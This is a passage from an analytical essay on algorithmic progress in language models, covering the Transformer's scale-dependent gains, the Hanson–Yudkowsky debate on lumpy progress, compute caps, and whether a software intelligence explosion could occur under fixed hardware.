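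Epoch AI's guess of 10x a year is higher because it includes post-training and relies more on studies of test performance. Anson Ho says the guess might change from day to day. He also notes that developers can train models to do well on particular tests, which would exaggerate progress. At that rate, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would bring a millionfold gain in efficiency. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that, so Ho suggests that better data and scale-dependent methods explain the rest.

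### Progress that scaling can't explain

Researchers can separate new improvements from the scaling of old ones by comparing models from different years that used the same amount of compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a newer OpenAI model that was trained with about as much compute but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this comparison, Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improved by 2x to 5x a year. Both models are Transformers, so the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM can't explain the improvement.

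Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the compute used for the largest models has grown about 5x a year over the longer run. If compute did grow slowly that year, scaling old ideas can't have contributed much to the improvement. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely cause. However, the compute count may be too low if it leaves out compute used for larger models that wrote some of the training text.

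*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tests whether extra compute improves models' scores more than it used to. It uses models released since late 2022 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The estimated benefit was larger in every later period than in the first, but none of the increases was statistically significant.

This is weak evidence against recent scale-dependent improvements. The estimated slope was 20 percent steeper in one later period than in the first. If that difference were real, the later models' gain would grow by about 1.6x with each tenfold increase in compute, faster than most of the gains measured within the Transformer family. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* couldn't test for scale dependence because it had too few suitable models across a wide enough range of compute.

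### Which explanations are compatible?

The Transformer and better data could both have produced large gains, since the evidence for them mostly covers different years and different measures. The reconstruction for 2012 to 2023 measures loss and starts from an LSTM. Millidge's argument and the experiment on recipes and data concern benchmark performance after the Transformer became standard. A 12x benchmark gain from better data is therefore compatible with the 6.5x gap in the reconstruction.

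The two causes may also interact. Better data could help more in larger runs, by making a model's scaling curve steeper, or it could help less, as a strict filter does. Multiplying the Transformer's 352x by the 12x from data would be a mistake, because nobody has measured both gains on the same models, at the same scale and with the same test.

Whitfill's criticism is compatible with both explanations because it concerns the size of the trend, not its cause. If he is right that the original estimate is too high, there is less progress to explain.

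The evidence is harder to reconcile with two simpler accounts. If the 22,000x gain had come from new methods that worked equally well at every scale, Gundlach and colleagues should have found a gain much larger than 100x in small models. If progress since 2018 had come only from scaling the Transformer, gpt-oss-20b should be about as good as GPT-3.

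## Do a few ideas dominate, and does that support the lumpy view?

On a log scale, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the progress from 2012 to 2023 to two scale-dependent changes, although the figure depends on a long extrapolation of the LSTM's curve. If the figure is even roughly right, it bears on a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether AI systems could come to improve themselves very quickly. They debated in a series of blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011, and much of their disagreement was about how large individual insights are.

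### Hanson: many small gains

In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018), Hanson argues against the lumpy view that a team with one large insight might get far ahead of everyone else. He expects rapid change once AI can replace most workers, but he expects it to be spread across the world rather than concentrated in one system. He argues that research clearly shows most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, though he allows for exceptions such as nuclear weapons.

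Hanson's most concrete evidence is citation data. If we divide each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year, most disciplines have the same distribution. Larger advances should attract more citations, so an unusually lumpy field should have an unusually uneven distribution. Hanson expected machine learning not to have one. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he adds that the most-cited papers receive a fairly small fraction of all citations. He also describes a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement.

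Citations measure the size of an advance only indirectly. Hanson notes that they might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, which would make every field look the same, though he thinks this is unlikely. A citation curve shared across fields would show only that machine learning is no lumpier than other fields. *Lumpiness*, a page of notes on Hanson's use of the term, says it is unclear how uneven a distribution must be to count as lumpy.

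Hanson thinks that large ideas exist, but that they usually need many small, complementary ones before they work, which smooths out progress. He is more skeptical about architecture. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after the 2011 debate, he argues that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, and that new architecture "deserves only small credit" for recent success.

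### Yudkowsky: a few deep insights

Yudkowsky thinks important inventions often depend on finding what Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), calls "the secret sauce". The Wright brothers, for example, built the first plane that could fly, rather than quadrupling the wingspan of one that couldn't. Likewise, Yudkowsky expects the first AI that transforms the world to come from a discovery about how to make machines truly intelligent, not from adding parameters to GPT-3.

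He offered AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, as evidence. It used none of the knowledge people had built up about the game, yet played better than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one large advance is weak evidence about the overall distribution of advances, just as one large earthquake shouldn't much change our estimate of how earthquakes are distributed. He conceded that two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

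Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also argues from evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Strong selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if a bigger brain had been enough, humans would probably have evolved from our apelike ancestors much faster. He infers that most of the difference lies in better algorithms. Those algorithms must also have made larger brains more worthwhile, because the brain grew even though it uses a lot of energy. If extra brain tissue had been of little use, a more efficient algorithm would have let the brain shrink and do the same work.

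Gundlach and colleagues measured something similar in language models. Extra compute lowers a Transformer's reducible loss by a larger percentage than an LSTM's, so the better algorithm raises the return on compute. Yudkowsky writes that more hardware also raises the return on better algorithms. In his example, a $1 million innovation that improves all of a company's processes by 1 percent is a terrible purchase for a $10 million company and a great one for a $1 billion company. In the same way, more hardware makes an algorithmic improvement more valuable even if its multiplier never changes.

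### Why the findings seem to favor the lumpy view

Gundlach and colleagues write that algorithmic progress "appears more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest". They describe long periods of small refinements, interrupted by rare changes of architecture, and suggest that future progress may also depend on new architectures. The four later Transformer components they tested give a combined gain of only 1.33x. Even the small gains are uneven. Of the six changes they measured separately, moving the normalization and switching to AdamW account for nearly two thirds of the total gain on a log scale.

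Their results also weaken one argument for the granular view, that Ho and colleagues' steady trend looks like the product of a constant flow of small ideas. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from Gundlach and colleagues' research group, suggests that such a trend may come from scaling compute instead, so a smooth trend is no longer good evidence against large insights.

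The Transformer may not be the only large idea. Forethought also cites mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning on checkable problems. It says the latter, combined with step-by-step reasoning, probably produced the largest single improvement in AI performance of the last few years. That improvement was in what models can do, so totals based on pretraining loss don't include it.

The Transformer and AlphaGo Zero, which both appeared in 2017, arguably meet Hanson's condition of two large advances in a row, but people picked these examples because they were large. To learn how the sizes of advances are distributed, we would need a sample not selected for size. Gundlach and colleagues' punctuated pattern has a similar weakness, because the eleven years they cover include only one change of architecture.

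### Does the concentration survive at small scale?

Gundlach and colleagues' total for 2023 leaves out better data and better tokenizers because they consider the available estimates highly uncertain. They include both in a total for small models, at a loss of 5.3, which a Transformer can reach with about 10^15 FLOP. The table divides the small-model total in two ways, one using fitted scaling curves and the other using individual training runs. The last column adds the same data and tokenizer estimates to the 2023 total. Percentages are log shares.

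| Improvement | Small scale, fitted curves | Small scale, individual runs | 2023 scale, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 5.9x (41%) | 2.2x (19%) | 352x (61%) |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | not included | not included | 3.7x (14%) |
| Four later Transformer components | 1.33x (7%) | 2.7x (25%) | 1.33x (3%) |
| Mixture-of-experts | 2x (16%) | 2x (17%) | 2x (7%) |
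| Better data | 3x (25%) | 3x (27%) | 3x (11%) |
| Tokenizers | 1.6x (11%) | 1.6x (12%) | 1.6x (5%) |
| Total | 76x | 57x | about 16,000x |

At small scale, the Transformer is either the largest gain, at less than half of the total, or a mid-sized one. Better data is also several ideas, since it involves collecting more widely from the web and improving how text is extracted and filtered. Someone who trained only small models could fairly describe the field's progress as granular.

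At 2023 scale, the Transformer still accounts for more than half of the total gain, even with data and tokenizers included. This result depends on the LSTM's exponent. At the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity range, where their total is 485x, the Transformer's gain is about 50x, and adding data and tokenizers lowers its share to about half. The share would be higher if the gain from data shrank with scale, as the gain from strict filtering does.

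### How long would the tail have to be?

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed a "long tail" of innovations. In their 2023 total, everything other than the Transformer comes to about 9.5x. The missing innovations would have to multiply that by about 37 to match the Transformer's 352x and reduce its log share to half. Twenty improvements of 1.2x each would be enough. If data and tokenizers supply 4.8x of the 37x, about eleven such improvements would cover the rest, which is not many for a large field over eleven years.

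The tail may not be this long. Small gains measured separately often combine to less than their product, and some shrink when researchers tune the older method properly. A tail this long would also raise the total to about 124,000x, which is within Ho and colleagues' wide interval but well above their central estimate of 22,000x. If that estimate is right and small improvements fill the whole gap, the Transformer's share is 59 percent. A long tail could plausibly reduce the Transformer's share to about half of measured progress, but it would be unlikely to make the Transformer one small improvement among many.

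After the Transformer, progress seems to have come in smaller steps. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined old and new model recipes with old and new data, and found gains of 1.24x a year from recipes and 1.51x a year from data between 2019 and 2025. These rates fit modest improvements adding up steadily, although the experiment can't show how large each one was. The yearly steps were also uneven. In the largest runs, one newer recipe and one newer text collection did worse than their 2019 counterparts, perhaps because of noise or a poor match with the tests.

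Patel and Han also argue that the main contribution of new model recipes may have been to make more compute usable. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and communication between chips gets too slow. Better initialization, normalization and use of memory push these limits back. Such work counts for little or nothing in a log share of FLOP savings, even though a developer can't get the Transformer's large gain from a run that fails. This is a good example of Hanson's point that a large insight needs many small ones to work.

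### Amodei's multipliers

The tail could also consist of improvements that companies keep secret. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a rare description of them, which Steven Byrnes quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds many multipliers, mostly of about 1.2x, sometimes of 2x and very occasionally of 10x. He guessed that they added up to about 4x a year.

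Amodei's description could support either view, because he doesn't say how often the 10x multipliers occur. At 4x a year, one 10x multiplier equals about 1.7 years of progress.

| One 10x multiplier every | Its share of progress at 4x a year |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 83% |
| 3 years | 55% |
| 5 years | 33% |
| 10 years | 17% |

In the five-year case, about five 1.2x multipliers a year would account for the rest. That seems closest to his wording, but nobody outside the companies can check.

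Byrnes doubts Amodei's figure of 4x a year. Amodei has worked mainly on Transformer language models for at least seven years, and at that rate the total gain would be about 16,000x. Byrnes allows that progress may have been slower at first, but he thinks Amodei must still believe in a gain of at least 3,000x. His own estimate is less than 10x since 2018, leaving out the Chinchilla correction, better data and methods for handling long texts. He multiplies 3x for mixture-of-experts models, at most 1.5x for five smaller changes combined, and 2x for anything he overlooked.

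Byrnes suspects that much of the difference comes from double counting, because Amodei may treat engineering work as algorithmic progress when outsiders have already counted it as more or better hardware. He also argues that such optimizations have limits. A company can't use more than 100 percent of a chip's capacity or store a number in less than one bit. In one public competition to train a small model quickly, updating a software library saved 9 percent of the time, but gains like that can't keep multiplying for years.

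Byrnes concedes that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows more about it than almost anyone. Byrnes's arithmetic is still a good reason not to multiply a company's internal gains by its growth in compute. If the full 3,000x were real and came on top of the early Transformer, the Transformer's log share would be about 42 percent. With Byrnes's 10x and the Chinchilla correction, it would be about 62 percent. These shares are rough because Amodei's multipliers are for cost rather than FLOP.

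### A large gain need not be a sudden one

Defenders of the granular view can reply that a gain that depends on compute arrives gradually, as compute grows. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the Transformer's gain rose from 77x at the typical compute of 2017 to 352x at that of 2023, or about 29 percent a year. No one could have noticed this growth as a single event, because each larger Transformer was the next point on the Transformer's own scaling curve. The growth appears only when Transformers are compared with huge LSTMs that nobody trained.

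This reply covers only part of the gain, because on a log scale about three quarters of the 352x was already available in 2017, when developers could switch. Whether the switch was a jump depends on the pace of progress at the time. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years of past progress would have produced the same improvement. It finds that jumps of more than about ten years are rare in any technology, with around five verified cases.

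| Transformer's gain | Years of progress, physical compute only | Years of progress, effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2x, over other architectures of the same date | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 77x, over a plain LSTM | 2.8 | 1.6 |

The table uses Ho and colleagues' growth rates for 2014 to 2023, about 4.6x a year for physical compute and 14x for effective compute. The physical compute rate is the safer comparison, because the effective compute rate may include some of the Transformer's gain. At either rate, switching to the Transformer was worth less than three years of growth. The 7.2x figure is also closer to what developers experienced in 2017, because the best recurrent translation systems already used attention. Adding attention was a separate, earlier step that had already provided part of the Transformer's advantage over a plain LSTM.

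A scale-dependent idea can still cause a jump if someone finds it late. If nobody had thought of the Transformer until 2023, developers switching from plain LSTMs would have gained 352x at once. Forethought argues that such a long delay is unlikely because an idea becomes easier to find as its advantage grows. By 2026, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM, perhaps by 100x instead of 1,000x. This argument seems right for an idea that someone can stumble on in parts, but it is less convincing for one that gives no benefit until several parts work together.

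Small gains can also have sudden effects. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, though the rate of progress is the same. A commenter on Hanson's essay makes a similar point about the atomic bomb, whose explosive yield stayed at zero through many small advances until together they took it to 22 kilotons.

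Reinforcement learning may be a case of this in AI. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge says that the method needed both algorithmic breakthroughs and language models good enough to succeed at some problems by themselves. A model that never succeeds gets no rewards to learn from. Years of ordinary improvements in data and pretraining could have made possible what looked like a sudden leap.

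### Could small changes have replaced the Transformer?

A defender of the lumpy view can accept that the gain arrived gradually and still argue that the idea was a single discovery. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing after 2017, and this required no further insight. Developers improving the LSTM instead would have needed about 24 new ideas, each with a constant gain of 1.2x, to match the Transformer at the scale of 2017, and another eight by 2023.

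The history of the LSTM suggests that such a stream didn't exist. Researchers had worked on the LSTM for two decades, and Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2016 study that found many variants brought little benefit. xLSTM seems to scale as well as the Transformer, but it appeared only in 2024, and its matrix memory is a substantial redesign.

So small changes probably would not have been enough, as the lumpy view holds. But xLSTM also suggests that the Transformer was not the only way to overcome the LSTM's limits, and recurrent networks with attention matched the Transformer in translation within a year. If several different large ideas could have produced similar gains, the field would have lost less than 352x by missing any one of them.

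### Does a field quickly reach the ceiling of an approach?

Byrnes draws a different lesson from the history of language models, which he uses to compare two schools of thought. The first, which he loosely associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, says that people who start using a machine-learning approach soon get close to the best efficiency it allows with the available data and hardware. The second says that each approach leaves room for a huge collection of improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and add up to orders of magnitude. Byrnes argues that the Transformer's history supports the first school if its efficiency has improved by less than 10x since 2018.

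In this version of the lumpy view, the large gains come from changing the approach, and little remains to be gained afterward. Byrnes cares about it because he expects a future AI approach that doesn't resemble language models. He thinks powerful AI might arrive suddenly if the field could quickly make that approach efficient. Christiano, however, expects gradual progress, so people who agree that an approach has a ceiling can still disagree about whether powerful AI will arrive suddenly.

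Byrnes doesn't consider this strong evidence, and his 10x is probably too low at large scale. Replacing his 3x for mixture-of-experts models with the 7x that Tian and colleagues measured near 10^22 FLOP raises his total to about 21x. Image recognition also seems to fit the first school less well. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, fell 44-fold in seven years. Byrnes's claim is about efficiency with given data, so better data isn't a counterexample.

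The Transformer may also have more room for improvement than it seemed to a few years ago. Millidge describes 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of scaling up models and data, but sees signs that methods have begun to contribute more. His examples include the optimizer Muon and a more memory-efficient form of attention from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Muon's 1.4x gain is small, but researchers found it seven years after the Transformer, in a part of training that many had studied.

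### Which versions of each view gain support?

The evidence counts against Hanson's claim that new architecture deserves only small credit. The Transformer accounts for 19 to 41 percent of progress even in small models, and probably for half or more at the scale of 2023. His claim that success comes from running old methods on more hardware is better supported, since the Transformer's gain grew that way after 2017. The evidence does little to weaken his broader claim that most innovation consists of small improvements, because one large transition is consistent with it and most of the gains researchers have measured since then are small.

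The findings support Yudkowsky's view that better algorithms raise the return on hardware, at least for this one architecture change. They fit less well with his statement that most of the story in AI has been about software rather than hardware. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, growth in physical compute contributed more than better algorithms did from 2014 to 2023, and part of the algorithmic gain depended on the extra compute. Whether human-level AI needs a further deep insight remains open, because experiments on predicting text can't show whether something essential is missing.

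Hanson and Yudkowsky cared most about whether one team could get far ahead of the rest. The Transformer is a poor test of this because Google's researchers published it. But an insight whose gain grows with compute is most useful to whoever has the most compute. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, a team with only 10^15 FLOP would have gained about 6x from the early Transformer, while one with 10^22 would have gained several hundred. Such an idea could help the best-funded company pull further ahead but would do much less for a small team. Hanson thought it quite unlikely that a new architecture could take a team "from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks". He seems to have underestimated how much architecture matters, but the findings give some support to that conclusion.

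## What happens to algorithmic progress if training compute stops growing?

If an idea's gain depends on compute, the gain stops rising when training runs stop growing. Further progress then has to come from new ideas, better data or better post-training. Good new ideas may also be harder to recognize, because developers normally test ideas in small runs, where an idea that needs scale can look unimpressive.

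### Testing ideas in small runs

Testing every idea at full scale would take too much compute, so developers test in stages. Suppose a lab tests 1,000 ideas at 10^17 FLOP each, the best 100 at 10^18, the best 10 at 10^19 and the best one at 10^20. Each stage uses 10^20 FLOP, so the whole process uses 4 × 10^20. Testing all 1,000 ideas at the final scale would use 10^23.

This process can go wrong in two ways. If an idea's gain fades with scale, a later stage will show it, and the laboratory has wasted only some compute. If an idea does badly at 10^17 FLOP but would have done well at 10^20, the laboratory drops it and never learns that it works at scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms may even reduce performance in small runs and improve it in large ones.

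The first problem seems to be common. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Some of these gains may fade at larger scale, as the gain from a strict data filter does. Others may have been overestimated from the start. When a laboratory picks the best of 1,000 noisy results, many of the changes it picks scored well partly by luck, and they will tend to do worse in the next test even if their true gains are the same at every scale.

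OpenAI prepared for GPT-4.5 with "a number of very large de-risking runs," according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a talk by members of the team. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, an automated summary of the talk, adds that the team used scaling studies to check that each feature's benefit persisted, and was surprised by how some components scaled.

A safeguard that takes less compute is to train the old and new methods at several small scales and compare the slopes of their loss curves. If the new method's slope is steeper, researchers can detect a gain that grows with scale before the new method overtakes the old one. This works when the difference in slope is large. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 GPUs, which was enough to show a clear difference between the LSTM and the Transformer.

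Small differences are much harder to see. Chen and colleagues found a rise from 1.12x to 1.25x, which at the Modern Transformer's scaling exponent corresponds to an increase in the reducible-loss advantage from about 1 percent to about 2 percent. A tuning error of 1 percent would be enough to hide the trend.

Some ideas produce no measurable trend across small training runs. Epoch AI suggests that training from human feedback and training models to reason would both have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. People could have thought of either idea when models were that small, but they needed larger models to find out whether it worked.

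### How much compute did past ideas need?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations used to pretrain two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute of all the training runs in the paper that introduced it. Nine of the 36 needed almost no compute, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. For the rest, the compute grew 2.53x a year (95 percent interval: 1.86x to 3.38x). Compute per dollar grew only about 1.3x a year, so researchers were also spending more.

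Barnett suggests that later work could compare the compute used to develop an innovation with the size of the gain it produced. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates make this comparison possible for a few innovations.

| Innovation | Compute in the original experiments (FLOP) | Gain, from Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10^19 | 352x over the LSTM at the scale of 2023 |
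| Rotary position encoding | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1.44x |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10^20 | 1.09x |
| SwiGLU activation function | 5.6 × 10^20 | 1.17x |
| Chinchilla rule | 1.05 × 10^23 | 3.7x at the scale of 2023 |

Of the five ideas, the Transformer had the largest gain and took the least compute to develop. All the experiments in the Transformer paper together used less than a third of the compute needed to train one English-to-French model of GNMT, Google's older translation system. This is hard to reconcile with Josephson, who reports that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The Transformer's gain grew with scale, but it was already several-fold in tiny runs. A scale-dependent idea is hard to find only if its gain is small at the scales where people test it.

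The Chinchilla rule fits Josephson's description better. It gives almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP, and the experiments behind it used about a third as much compute as training GPT-3. But once someone knew that the vocabulary table was the problem, Pearce and Song could show this with five tiny models, using very little compute.

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, the earlier work that each idea built on, and later tests at larger scale, so he treats them as lower bounds on the compute that researchers used. The compute they needed could be lower than these totals, because researchers with less compute would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

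### Progress at constant compute

For training runs of 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total algorithmic gain of about 20x from 2012 to 2023. They suggest that algorithms may have improved more slowly than hardware at this scale, because Moore's law, the rule that chips' computing power doubles about every two years, would give 32x over a decade. But the 20x excludes better data and better tokenizers. Including their rough estimates of 3x for data and 1.6x for tokenizers raises the total to about 96x, which would suggest that algorithms improved faster than hardware.

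Forethought's essay on scale-dependent algorithms estimates a total efficiency gain of 155x for training runs that stay at 10^18 FLOP and 21,400x for runs that grow as they did historically. It concludes that progress would have been about half as fast if compute had stayed constant, with efficiency doubling every 13 months instead of every 7. Both totals come from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. The fits in the current version imply about 160x at 10^18 FLOP but only 3,360x at the typical compute of 2023. By these figures, runs that stayed at 10^18 FLOP would have kept a little over 60 percent of the progress up to 2023, measured on a log scale.

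Nearly all of the 160x comes from the switch to the Transformer. Later improvements add only 2.6x over six years, a doubling about every four years, though this again excludes data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found that recipes and datasets together gained 1.57x a year at a constant 10^19 FLOP, which is a doubling every 18 months. But that rate was measured on small test runs, and the people who developed the recipes and datasets had access to more and more compute during those years.

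The answer also depends on the level at which compute stays constant. If developers had been able to use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for each run in 2012 and never got any more, the Transformer would have given them a 352x gain as soon as they adopted it, according to Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation. All the improvements together would have given them the full 3,360x. So the low total at 10^18 FLOP partly reflects how small those runs are.

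A slowdown does appear if the comparison starts just after the switch to the Transformer. With compute held at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, later improvements give a gain of about 10x by 2023. With compute growing as it did, the gain over the LSTM rises from 77x to 3,360x, a factor of about 44. The difference is the part of the Transformer's gain that came from scaling it up. If the field stopped scaling today, its existing ideas would no longer produce this kind of growth, but any new idea would give its full large-scale gain as soon as someone found it.

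### The software intelligence explosion

The effect of constant compute matters most in the debate about a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research while hardware stays the same. They find better algorithms and data, which make them more capable or let their owner run more copies. The larger or better research force then finds further improvements, and the cycle repeats.

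Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research, usually called r. Each doubling of the total research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. If the size of the AI research force is proportional to software efficiency, twice as many researchers do that work, and the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. For example, each doubling takes about 21 percent less time than the last if r is 1.5, and about 26 percent more if r is 0.75. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

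In his Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho argues that these estimates credit researchers with progress that came partly from larger training runs. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, for example, models software progress as the product of research labor and compute for experiments, with no separate input for the size of training runs. If scaling produced much of the past progress, research alone produced less, and r should be lower. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts this point and says that if progress would be half as fast with constant training compute, r would be half as large, which "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion." Halving r takes it below the threshold of 1 only if r is now between 1 and 2.

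Ho also makes a correction in the other direction, because some estimates of r assume software progress of 3x a year and his best guess is 10x. He says this would raise r several-fold, but on the log scale used in r's definition, it roughly doubles r. Halving r for scale dependence would then bring it back to about where it started. This cancellation is unreliable because the 10x includes better data and post-training, while the evidence for halving concerns only pretraining loss. That evidence also comes from a comparison at 10^18 FLOP, and an explosion would start with far larger runs.

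Ho now considers an explosion less likely than he did before he looked into the question. He still gives about a 15 percent chance to an extreme version in which software improves by five orders of magnitude in a year.

Forethought's essay on scale-dependent algorithms draws a second, opposite inference from the same evidence. It groups possible improvements into pools, each of which opens when compute passes a certain level. If the important ideas of the past came from pools that opened as training runs grew, the past is a poor guide, because the pools at today's scale may hold more or fewer ideas than the earlier ones. An explosion that began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP might find many algorithms researchers could not have found at 10^27. The essay compares this to the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do many things no other primate's can.

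This is a good reason to be uncertain about r, but only a weak reason to raise it. No new pools of ideas open during an explosion, because the hardware is fixed, so the argument can only apply to ideas that recent growth in compute has already brought within reach. There could be many, since researchers have had little time to explore the largest scales, but we can't infer the number from an analogy with brains.

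Ho accepts that automated researchers might get around the bottleneck by finding ideas with very steep scaling curves, or many ideas that help equally at every scale. But he objects that human researchers would probably have found such ideas already if they were easy to find. One can reply that AI researchers might be far more numerous and capable than human ones.

Fixed hardware would still slow down millions of AI researchers. A company that uses its whole cluster for three months on one frontier run could instead spend that time on a hundred tests at 1 percent of that scale, but it can't do both. The researchers could propose steep ideas quickly but would have to wait to confirm them. They could avoid the wait only if they became much better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Pearce and Song's low-compute experiment suggests that such prediction is sometimes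 possible, at least with hindsight.

Better data is probably the strongest objection to Ho's bottleneck argument, and Ho raises it himself. If most progress comes from data, as *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argues, AI researchers could keep improving data without larger training runs. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in pretraining data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error, for example by training small models on different datasets and comparing them.

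But small models may mislead them here too, since strict filtering helps small models more than large ones. Also, most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same web crawl, and selecting repeatedly from a fixed collection eventually stops producing better datasets.

Forethought's essay on data adds that data gets harder to improve once it matches the best human work, because developers can no longer pay experts to write better data. AI systems would have to produce it themselves, for example by thinking about each problem for longer. Forethought expects this to slow every later step by about the same proportion, so progress could still accelerate. That may be right, but the uniform slowdown is an assumption. If each improvement in data quality above the human level is harder than the last, r falls as well.

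### Limits on the size of training runs

Some AI governance proposals would cap training compute. Forethought's essay on scale-dependent algorithms discusses one of them, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which recommends limiting training runs to 10^24 FLOP. The proposal would also restrict research on algorithms, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 3x a year. At that rate, a 10^24 FLOP run five years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. If holding compute constant halved the rate of progress on a log scale, the equivalent would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

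Forethought infers that a cap on training runs would work better than its supporters thought, and that there is less need to ban research. Forethought also infers that plans to slow algorithmic progress while letting compute grow would work less well. *AI 2040* proposes such a plan, with the largest training runs growing from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 in 2035. Forethought doubts that this would work, since larger runs make scale-dependent ideas more obvious and bring new ones within reach.

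The argument for caps has the same weakness as the argument about r. The slower rate comes from runs of 10^18 FLOP, and the proposed cap is a million times higher. Developers working just below the cap would get most of the benefit of a new scale-dependent idea. They could also keep improving their data and use larger models trained before the cap to teach smaller ones.

Barnett concludes from his catalog of 36 innovations that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The most compute-intensive innovation took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP across all its experiments, so researchers could have developed every one of them under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2 did, and about half could have been developed on no more than eight H100 chips.

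His method may understate the effect of strict caps. By a count from his table, only about a third of the innovations fit within both 10^21 FLOP and eight H100s. Many of those that meet only the compute limit are ways to spread training over a large number of chips, which would be of little use under a strict cap. He also counts each innovation once, whatever its gain, and asks only whether researchers could have made the discovery, while Gundlach and colleagues ask how much efficiency developers got from it. A cap could therefore greatly reduce the gains even if researchers could still make almost all of the discoveries.

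Compute caps may also affect discovery more in the future. If Barnett's trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP to develop, excluding innovations that need almost no compute. But Barnett points out that researchers would adapt, and might turn to ideas that need less compute to develop and work better in small models.

If a cap on training compute ended after some years, algorithmic progress could jump suddenly. Researchers would have kept finding ideas while the cap held, including some whose gains looked modest at that scale but increase with compute. Once training runs could grow again, developers would get the larger gains from these ideas at about the same time.
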